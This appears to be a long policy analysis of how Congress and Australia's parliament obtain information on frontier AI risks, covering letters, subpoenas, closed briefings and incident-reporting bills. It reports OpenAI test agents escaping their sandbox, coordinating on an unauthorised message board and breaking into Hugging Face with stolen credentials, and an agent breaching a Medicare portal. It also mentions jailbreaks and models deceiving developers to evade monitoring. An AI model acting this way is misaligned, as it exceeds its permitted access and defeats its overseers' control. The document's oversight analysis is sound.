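The senators asked which officials decide to restrict a model, under what legal authority, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked how the government would distinguish an isolated "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) from a flaw that the developer can fix, and from an ability too dangerous to release. House members had asked some of the same questions in June, and any answer the department gave them had not settled the matter for the senators.

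The senators did not ask for the technical evidence behind the June order in any of their nine questions. A full reply would therefore tell them how officials intend to make such decisions, but not whether officials made this one well. To judge that, a committee would need the evaluations that the House members requested.

The senators asked how the government records changes that officials ask a developer to make "formally or informally", perhaps while hinting at export controls if it refuses. They had reason to ask, since OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration. Duncan recounts that officials had earlier considered export controls because they were worried about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic ended the company's access. When the government can get its way through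 a conversation, a committee may have no order to request, only emails and the memories of the people involved.

The senators' best argument was that because Congress had delegated control over exports to the executive, the executive must keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it uses that control. Lutnick had expressly relied on a statute, whereas a president can say that a directive such as NSPM-13 rests on his own constitutional powers.

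Their letter cites no provision that would oblige the officials to reply. A committee that wanted the department's file would have to establish whether the confidentiality clause in the export control statute entitles committees to such records on request, and whether the senior minority member can make the request as well as the chair. If only the chair can, Democrats have to wait until January 2027 to use the clause.

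### NSPM-11, a public memorandum with a secret annex

Presidents can choose to publish security directives. On 5 June 2026, three days after his order on AI testing, Trump signed NSPM-11, on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, and published the full text as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).

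The memorandum tells agencies to adopt advanced AI models faster and from several suppliers. They must also make sure that no company can, without government approval, disable or significantly alter an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

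The Defense Department had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and must now review the policy every year. By the same date, the government was to issue a classified annex to the memorandum and rules for AI in national security computer systems. The NSA's director and others had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate".

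The memorandum does not require anyone to send any of this material to Congress, but its publication still helps committees because staff can get the titles, responsible officials and deadlines from the text. A committee can request the updated weapons policy by number and the written exceptions by date. It also knows that there should be a classified annex. Most committees knew less than this about Bush's directives in 1991.

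The secret annex is the obvious weakness. The public text states that humans will remain accountable and agencies will respect civil liberties, but it does not reveal what the annex permits. The annex might contain only technical details that would help an enemy, or it might also contain exceptions to the public rules. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees would have to read it to find out. They are in roughly the same position as Langevin was with NSPM-13, except that they know what to ask for.

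### Which kinds of pressure worked

Restricting funds has had some effect. In the defence Act for fiscal 2018, Congress demanded a report on national policy for cyberspace and cyber warfare. Until the report arrived, the Pentagon agency that runs military communications could spend no more than 60 per cent of certain funds for supporting the White House's communications and situation staff. The restriction was well targeted because it inconvenienced the people responsible for the delay without touching a weapons programme that legislators wanted. The next year's Act, passed in August 2018, asked for an update to "the report provided to the Congress", which suggests that the president had complied.

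Congress received a report written for it instead of the president's instructions to the military. The report was probably out of date almost immediately, because NSPM-13 took effect at about the same time as Congress was asking for the update.

The table sets this beside the other attempts.

| Pressure | What Congress got | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from Conyers and GAO for Bush's directives | No directives, and a threat of executive privilege | No success by January 1992 |
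| Limit on White House communications money, December 2017 | A report on cyber policy | Apparently eight months or less |
| Letter from four committee leaders about NSPM-13, February 2019 | No reply, according to the committee | More than four months |
| House vote and press coverage, July 2019 | A promise of access | Less than two weeks |
| Defence Act, December 2019 | A chance to read NSPM-13 | About eleven weeks |
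| Leak of the order to Anthropic, June 2026 | The text, without the evidence behind it | Less than a week |

Letters alone have rarely won Congress access to security directives, even when members of both parties signed them, but they did make later steps easier. The leaders of the Armed Services Committee could tell the House that they had tried a polite request and it had failed. Because Thornberry, a Republican, had signed, the White House could not dismiss the request as a Democratic attack on the president.

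The effects of the July 2019 House vote and the publicity around it are hard to separate, because *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in the same week. The promise that followed did not give legislators access to the directives. They got access only after a law was enacted, and the administration missed that law's deadline by at least six weeks.

Congress can get provisions enacted through the annual defence bill because presidents want the rest of the bill. *The Militarization of Cyberspace?* (Garcia, 2021) explains that the bill has become the main vehicle for cybersecurity laws because Congress has struggled to pass them separately. Provisions usually need some connection to national security to be included. That favours the armed services committees over others, such as the House Science Committee, and makes it easier to attach conditions to the NSA's tests than to a civilian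 office's.

Leaks are much faster, but a legislature cannot rely on them because someone who has the document must want the public to see it. Lutnick's letter went to Anthropic, which disagreed with it, whereas NSPM-13 went to officials who had little to gain from exposing it. A leaker also chooses what to release. The Lutnick letter revealed the government's stated fear and the statute it relied on, but legislators still could not examine the finding that had alarmed officials.

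An annual bill can create a disclosure duty before the next dispute starts, though it is too slow to extract a particular document during an AI review that lasts at most 30 days. Congress could extend the approach of section 1642 to AI by requiring written notice to the armed services committees within 15 days of any presidential directive on testing frontier models and of any order restricting one. Under that rule, Lutnick's letter would have been due by 27 June, three days before the department lifted the controls.

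## Getting safety records from AI companies

AI companies cannot classify their own files or invoke executive privilege, so a congressional committee has a stronger legal claim to OpenAI's incident logs than to an NSA test report. But in 2026 legislators mostly requested such records by letter, so the companies could decide what to send.

### From a letter to contempt

Any member of Congress can write to a company and set a deadline, but the company breaks no law by missing it. Only a subpoena creates a legal duty to respond, and only the full House or Senate can start to punish a refusal.

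| Tool | Who controls it | What the company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Bad publicity, or a subpoena if the writer has a chair's support |
| Invitation to testify | The committee's chair | The same |
| Closed session or private interview | The committee's chair | The same, unless a subpoena requires attendance |
| Subpoena | The majority, through the chair or a committee vote | A contempt vote |
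| Contempt | A majority of the full House or Senate | Prosecution, or a court order to comply |

Witnesses sometimes turn down invitations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined in 2025 to testify about his company's chatbots, according to *ICYMI*, from Sen. Hawley's office.

After a contempt vote, the chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department. The department may decline to prosecute, and a conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in jail but does not force the company to hand over the documents. The chamber can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order faces penalties that can grow until it obeys. Each chamber can also detain a defiant witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

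Enforcing a subpoena in court is slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. This took ten months even with a unanimous Senate and a very unpopular company, and an AI developer can release several new models in that time.

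Most disputes end in bargaining. The National Law Review's *The Blue Tsunami* (2026), a guide for companies expecting investigations, advises them to negotiate a narrower request with committee staff. It also advises them to answer accurately and completely, but to leave out unnecessary details that could create further risk. This is sensible legal advice, and it is why a committee should ask for specific documents as well as an explanation.

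A company generally cannot sue a committee to block a subpoena, because the Constitution protects legislative work from such lawsuits. To contest the subpoena, the company has to refuse to comply and wait to see whether the chamber acts. The executive branch may also intervene, as it did when AT&T was ready to hand over its wiretap letters. If an AI company's files included the NSA's classified results, the administration could try to block their release too.

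### Why a trade secret is not a veto

In the 1970s several companies tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, from giving their confidential records to Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a House subcommittee wanted Ashland's estimates of its natural gas reserves, which the FTC had already collected. Ashland argued that the law barred the FTC from making trade secrets public. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the FTC because Ashland had not shown that giving the estimates to Congress would necessarily make them public.

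The same court went further in *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), holding that the FTC could not deny a congressional committee confidential documents merely because they contained trade secrets, and that judges must presume committees will handle such documents responsibly. It relied on the same presumption in *FTC v. Owens-Corning* (1980), a dispute over the terms on which companies would comply with FTC subpoenas.

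These rulings could help a committee obtain an AI developer's material from CAISI or the NSA. An agency's promise of confidentiality to a developer does not by itself bind Congress. However, developers might share less in voluntary tests if they expected committees to collect copies.

The three cases concerned records that an agency held or was seeking, so they do not directly settle what a company must give directly to a committee. But their reasoning applies well there too, because trade secret law is aimed at competitors, and a committee is not one. A committee can also reduce the risk of disclosure by agreeing to limit who reads the material. When Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded chatbot records from several technology companies in 2025, he invited them to discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff if anything was proprietary, according to his office's *Hawley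 Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

A committee's demand must still meet several conditions. One is a valid legislative purpose, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress has no power to expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. An AI safety inquiry can easily meet this condition while Congress is considering bills on incident reporting and liability. A demand for a developer's entire training data would be harder to justify if the committee were only investigating one break-in.

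The subject must also fall within the committee's jurisdiction, and the questions must be relevant to that subject. Hawley's subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which makes it an unusual place to investigate OpenAI. Hawley asked in his letter to the company what would happen if AI agents hacked critical infrastructure, which is a reasonable connection to disasters. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with Census Bureau websites (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), which gave the subcommittee a second connection to its jurisdiction.

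Privilege is the other main limit. An executive can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate her, but a corporation has no such right. Companies also withhold communications with their lawyers. Committees have long claimed that they can decide whether to respect that privilege, though they often respect it. An AI company that has its lawyers investigate an incident may therefore have a better argument for withholding their report than for withholding the original logs.

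### What letters about the Hugging Face break-in produced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reconstructs these events from OpenAI's own account.

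The agents were supposed to work separately, but by 12 May they had begun to use an unauthorised message board. They got onto the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May but did not understand their significance. The agents gained administrative access to an OpenAI system on 26 June, and from 10 to 12 July they found and used credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and on 20 July connected it to the break-in. By then, Hugging Face had announced that it had been hacked.

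Congress made its first request on 31 July, when Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), was polite, set no deadline and did not ask for documents.

According to Office of Rep. Casar (2026), Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI on 10 August to publish its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. Some questions were about basic facts, such as when the agents had reached the internet. Others were requests for records showing how the company made decisions, including what level of risk it had assigned to the models before the test, when it had done so and who had decided. The legislators also asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI that such an incident might happen.

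The signatories also wanted hearings but could not call any. They needed help from Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to get AI executives under oath, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and complained that it pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and published reports, including those by outside researchers whom OpenAI had given access for six days. OpenAI did not release the logs or say how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, although it acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote.

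That footnote was a small gain because it gave Casar something specific to pursue. But he listed nine subjects on which OpenAI had not answered his questions, including whether the company had told law enforcement and what had happened to the credentials the models took. He set a second deadline of 15 September, but he had no more power to enforce it than the first.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on 9 September to ask whether OpenAI had denied the outside researchers any information, and why it had given them data for only a limited period (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked whether the company's board had rejected any recommendations from its safety committee. Those recommendations could be among the most revealing records a legislator can get, because they might show that somebody inside OpenAI had identified a danger and been overruled.

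### Hawley asks for internal records

Hawley opened his investigation the same day. He was much better placed to get records than Casar or Blumenthal, because his party, the Republicans, controlled the Senate and he could hold hearings as a subcommittee chairman. His letter asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions and provide records of its policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that he also wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions.

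Hawley had good reason to seek more than the published reports. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had redacted details about the unreleased model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that the outside researchers had been unable to question that model. The researchers also had not determined when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue the tests after detecting rogue behaviour. The internal messages could show whether the people who restarted the tests knew about the earlier warnings.

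OpenAI responded publicly that it had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, as quoted in Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. No one has publicly confirmed that OpenAI gave Hawley the internal communications.

Hawley held a public hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. He is president of METR, one of the two organisations whose researchers had examined the break-in. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that by then Hawley was also promoting a bill to make developers liable for harm caused by recklessly designed agents.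 Such a law might eventually bring out more records than his letter, since people who sue a company can demand its documents.

On the day of the hearing, California's attorney general announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. The company told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. By then, members of Congress had sent OpenAI at least five letters about the break-in, any of which it could have declined to answer without legal penalty.

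The letters did help show what information was missing. OpenAI's published timeline already covered much of what happened, so legislators could focus on why the company restarted the tests on 8 July and who approved it. But letters were still a poor way to get information that might embarrass the people answering them.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From 3 January they will control the committees' power to issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked on election night about how many there would be.

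Individual Democrats will not automatically gain this power. Casar will still need a committee chair's support to turn his 23 questions into a subpoena, and several chairs may want to run the investigation. Lau and colleagues note that some chairs were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A single panel could build expertise and would spare companies from answering the same questions from several committees, but with separate committees, the investigation is more likely to continue if one loses interest.

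Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but a Democratic chair could continue his inquiry. Keeping Hawley involved would make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the questions as partisan. House subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so a company that expects another change of majority has an incentive to delay complying.

Companies may receive more congressional demands partly because the administration is likely to resist the demands it receives. Investigators who cannot get documents from agencies may turn to private companies, which take a greater risk by refusing, according to The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*. Turning to companies could work well for AI safety, since a developer may have its own record of what the government's testers told it.

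However, the threat of prosecution will be weaker than it looks. A contempt referral from a Democratic House would go to Trump's Justice Department, which might not want to charge the head of an AI company that the president supports. Democrats may have to rely on civil lawsuits, which could easily take most of a year.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus offers a faster but weaker route. More than two dozen House members from both parties belong to it, and they plan to use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess AI incidents and inform Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what those contacts are willing to share.

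### The House Homeland Security briefings

Companies sometimes brief Congress without a dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on 23 April 2026, which a committee aide called "proactive engagement". The briefings covered the new models' implications for critical infrastructure and a White House accusation that China was copying American AI systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

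Anthropic returned on 13 May to brief the committee's members behind closed doors. A committee aide said the members watched a live demonstration of Mythos finding and reasoning about software vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. A demonstration can make a danger clear to someone who would learn little from a table of scores. But the company normally chooses the task, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the model fails or misbehaves.

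Attendance was another problem. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the May session, as did Ogles and Ramirez, who led the subcommittee on cybersecurity. Ramirez's office said staff would tell her what had happened. Meanwhile, committee Democrats were asking Anthropic for a classified briefing, so the closed session evidently had not covered everything they wanted to know.

The aide concluded from the demonstration that federal agencies needed access to the most advanced American models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion and a reasonable security argument for it. In a public hearing, an outside expert or a competitor could have challenged the aide's conclusion.

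The committee's members spoke more openly about another April briefing, on jailbroken models. They saw how such tools could help plan a school shooting or a bombing, and several then described their alarm to reporters without having to repeat the dangerous instructions. Ogles called what he saw "rather frightening" and said Congress was "light years behind".

### Australia and the Medicare portal

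Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI in public within weeks of learning that one of the company's agents had broken into a government system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

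Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the main dates in Australian time.

| Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June |
| OpenAI's security team documents the incident | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September |
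| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | Nine days after the email |
| OpenAI testifies in public | 6 October |
| The government releases its emails and texts | 23 November |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI had known about the incident for at least four of the twelve weeks between the breach and the email, and the government then caused further delays.

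The Australian AI inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer. Australian committees can summon witnesses, but enforcing a summons against an executive in California would be difficult.

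Kwon apologised publicly and said the delay happened because OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their "technical counterparties", which he said was "not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also supported mandatory disclosure and promised that OpenAI would notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. He said OpenAI had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

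OpenAI first contacted the Australian government privately, by email. It explained in general terms how the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Officials then exchanged worried messages about whether OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. These exchanges became public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and a minister released almost 100 pages. Those papers would not include any evidence the committee itself took in private.

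The documents are a useful check on Kwon's testimony. OpenAI sent its warning to a technical address, as he suggested, but the address was an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The company had not found a responsible official and made sure that person knew about the warning. The emails also show that OpenAI was not to blame for the whole delay, a fact an Australian minister might have preferred to leave out of a summary.

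### When closed evidence is justified

The best reason for a company to testify in private is that somebody could still exploit what it found. Casar asked in his letter how many previously unknown vulnerabilities OpenAI's models had discovered, whether developers had fixed them and whether other users were still exposed. A full public answer before the repairs were complete would have helped criminals, as would one about the Medicare portal while the agency was securing it.

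Once a company has fixed a vulnerability, it no longer has that reason to keep the details secret. A committee could hear the details in private and set a date for publishing the transcript, and the company could ask for a later date if the repairs took longer. Without a date, the company has little reason to tell the committee that secrecy is no longer necessary.

Details of how a company monitors its models may need longer protection, because hackers could use them, and so might a future model that encountered them in its training data. But legislators can discuss whether monitoring was switched on without explaining how to evade it. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that its monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. Knowing how often this happened would help Congress far more than an attacker.

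Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping designs from competitors. Blumenthal asked how particular technical changes to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, would affect the company's ability to oversee the model. A good answer might reveal valuable engineering, so OpenAI could reasonably ask to give part of the answer in private. It would have a much weaker case for refusing to say when managers learned of the break-in, because that information might damage its reputation but would not help a rival build a better model.

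Publicity about one company's failure can make its rivals safer. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry it had found none, according to KBC. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during its own review after the break-in. If OpenAI had described the Hugging Face break-in only to a closed committee, Anthropic might not have known what to look for.

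Publishing an account also lets outsiders correct it. After OpenAI published its report on the break-in, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Sen. Blumenthal's office. If legislators had only heard OpenAI's account in private, they could not have asked those researchers whether it was complete.

Companies may be more candid in private, particularly when they fear lawsuits, so a committee that refuses to hear them privately may learn less. It can ask for exploit details and model designs in a closed session with a written record, and still require the company to publicly disclose the dates, the number of incidents and the names of the executives who made the decisions. OpenAI had already published most of the dates before Hawley's hearing.

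## Reporting duties compared with voluntary disclosure

Members of Congress could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face had announced it. If both companies had kept it quiet, the members would not have known to ask. A reporting duty requires whoever holds the information to send it to a named body by a deadline, before anyone asks, and imposes some consequence for failing to do so.

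Voluntary disclosure covers anything a company or agency could legally have refused to share, such as a test result provided by agreement or a reply to a letter. It supplied most of what legislators learned about AI incidents in 2026. Reporting duties may not improve on this, because a law can require reports to go to an agency that never forwards them, or define an incident so narrowly that companies seldom have to report one.

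### The parts of a duty

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would have the Commerce Department designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers of those models would have seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it. For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. Moran calls the bill an early-warning mechanism, PYMNTS reported.

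The trigger is the event that starts the time limit for reporting. Moran's list of triggers includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of a model's weights, and evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. It also includes abilities that nobody has misused yet, such as the ability to attack critical infrastructure. A company that found its model could shut down a power grid would have to report this even if the model had never interacted with one. If the law required a report only after actual damage, legislators would first hear about the ability after a blackout.

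The required content of a report also matters, because a company can satisfy a bare duty to "report" with two sentences. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate intelligence committee sent to the full chamber in May, is more demanding in a clause about intelligence sharing with Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan. If officials decide to cut sharing with any of the three, the director of national intelligence would have 48 hours to notify both intelligence committees. The notice would have to give the reason, the kinds of information affected, the expected duration and the likely effect on security. An equivalent rule for AI models would have required officials to explain the June order against Anthropic by 14 June. House members were still writing to ask for the reasons on 18 June.

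Short deadlines tend to produce reports with little detail, since a company may need weeks to understand an incident. Moran's bill lets developers file an early report and add to it later, which gives them one less reason to delay.

Penalties are harder to design when an agency owes the report, because the government is unlikely to prosecute itself. Congress can instead withhold something the agency wants until it reports. The defence Act for fiscal 2026 forbids the Pentagon to eliminate certain teams that test its cyber defences unless it gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Act also limits spending on a military command initiative until the defence secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Congress could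 similarly require that an order restricting an AI model lapse after a few days unless the issuing department has explained it to a committee.

Companies also want to know who will see their reports. The U.S. Senate bill would create a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI Security Center shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies. Anything a company told the government under the pilot would be exempt from public records laws, and sharing it would not waive trade secret protection. The exemption clause withholds the material "from the public" but does not mention Congress, so a committee would have a good argument that it could still see it, especially given the 1970s rulings on trade secrets.

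### Duties already in law

Some reporting and audit duties already exist. The table covers three American states and the Pentagon. The dates for the state laws come from Tam, in *United States*, a guide for AI developers and their business partners.

| Law | In force | What it requires | Main gap for a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents | Many incidents that hurt nobody fall outside the definition |
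| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier safety rules with a similar definition of an incident | The same gap |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | A yearly audit may come long after an incident |
| US notice of sensitive military cyber operations | Already in force | The Pentagon tells the defence committees within 48 hours | It covers the armed forces and not AI companies |

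*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the California and New York laws with a draft federal bill of June 2026. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. They also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

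Neither approach is clearly broader. A company whose agents accessed the internet when they were not meant to, but hurt no one, might have had to report it under the draft but not under the state laws. California might have required a report about a model that hid its behaviour from its developer's monitors, while the draft might not have. If a legislator compared the number of reports under two such laws, the difference would mostly reflect how each law defines a reportable incident.

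Illinois's audits, by contrast, do not depend on the company noticing an incident. But they measure compliance with the rules and the company's own published commitments, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. A legislator would also need to read those commitments.

### What the agency passes on

When companies report to an agency, legislators depend on the agency to share the information. A law can permit or require the agency to forward the reports to the legislature, or require it to provide only regular totals with the companies' names removed.

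Permission to share a report protects an official who wants to share it, but it doesn't help a committee if the official would rather not. Anonymised totals are more dependable and can show a trend. A legislator who learned that developers had reported twelve losses of control in a year, up from three (invented figures), would know something was going wrong, but not whether one company was responsible for most of them or what the regulator had done about them.

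Anonymity is also hard to preserve because so few companies build frontier models. An agency may have to remove the date, victim and method of an attack to stop readers from guessing who was involved, and the report may then be too vague to use.

State legislators face these problems as much as members of Congress do. In the European Union, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so members of the European Parliament depend on the information the Commission must share or chooses to share.

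The 48-hour notice of cyber operations goes straight to the defence committees, so no other agency can hold it back. The Pentagon still has to judge first whether an operation counts as sensitive.

Moran's bill comes fairly close to this for AI companies. But only the most serious incidents would go to Congress, and the Commerce Department would presumably decide which those were, so it could avoid a hearing by rating an embarrassing incident as minor. Congress could guard against this by requiring a quarterly list of all reports the department received, with their severity ratings, so that a committee could ask about any that looked underrated. Another weakness is that the notice would go to committee chairs, which might leave senior minority members relying on a chair from the other party for the information.

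The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill also provides for sending certain reports securely to state attorneys general who opt in (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The same method would suit congressional committees, which could opt in once they had secure storage and cleared staff, and then receive the reports without requesting them.

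Yearly reports are a weaker option because they would be little use during an incident, though they might help legislators revise a law. An earlier bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department update Congress annually, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued for combining testing before release with reports of harm afterwards, so that the government can learn as the technology changes.

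### Would OpenAI have had to report the Medicare breach?

OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Each law's reporting deadline applies only if the incident meets that law's definition of a reportable incident.

California's SB 53 was already in force. Nobody died or was injured, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent hacked a third party, and there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI to escape monitoring. The breach probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident, unless the cost of securing the portal counted as loss of property. New York's similar definition would probably have excluded it too. In Illinois, an auditor might have asked whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, but not until 2028.

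The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model;
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

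The Medicare breach fell far below the catastrophic threshold, and nobody stole any weights. Loss of control fits best, because an agent that breaks into a government system while researching medical spending has done something its developer did not intend. But the bill's definitions do not include "loss of control". OpenAI could have argued that the term applies only when a developer cannot stop a model, and that it could have stopped this one at any time.

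Moran's bill is the most likely to have covered the breach, which was evidence that a model could attack a government system. For the bill to apply, the Commerce Department would have had to designate the model, and someone would have had to decide that a health insurer's statistics portal was critical infrastructure. If both had happened and the department had put the breach in the most serious category, the latest dates would have been as follows.

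| Event | Under Moran's bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knows about the breach | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells a government | By 19 August (US Commerce Department) | 10 September (Services Australia) |
| Senior politicians learn of it | By 21 August (Congress) | 19 September (Australian Prime Minister's office) |

The bill would have brought the first official report forward by 22 days. But the agent had entered the portal up to 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, so even a report filed on time could have come 61 days after the entry. Better monitoring would therefore have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

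The report would also have gone to American legislators, who would have learned of the breach in August, but the vulnerable server was in Australia. To protect its own systems, Australia would need a reporting duty that applied to foreign developers or a firm arrangement for the United States to pass on warnings.

### What voluntary arrangements have produced

Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing agreements with CAISI have apparently produced nothing for legislators to read since the centre stopped publishing in June 2026.

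In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it focused largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, replied in October that moral authority was not enough with so much profit at stake. He also pointed to a collective action problem, in which a company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind.

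The accord now has a deadline. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This is faster than legislation usually moves, and it might produce useful evidence. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, and an auditor who starts work at the end of December will have no findings for some time. The auditor also works for the company, which may not want to show Congress the findings.

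Congress can use the accord in two ways. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The intelligence committees already oversee his office, so they can ask him in January which companies met the deadline. The voluntary promise can also produce auditors' reports, which a committee can subpoena by name once they are written.

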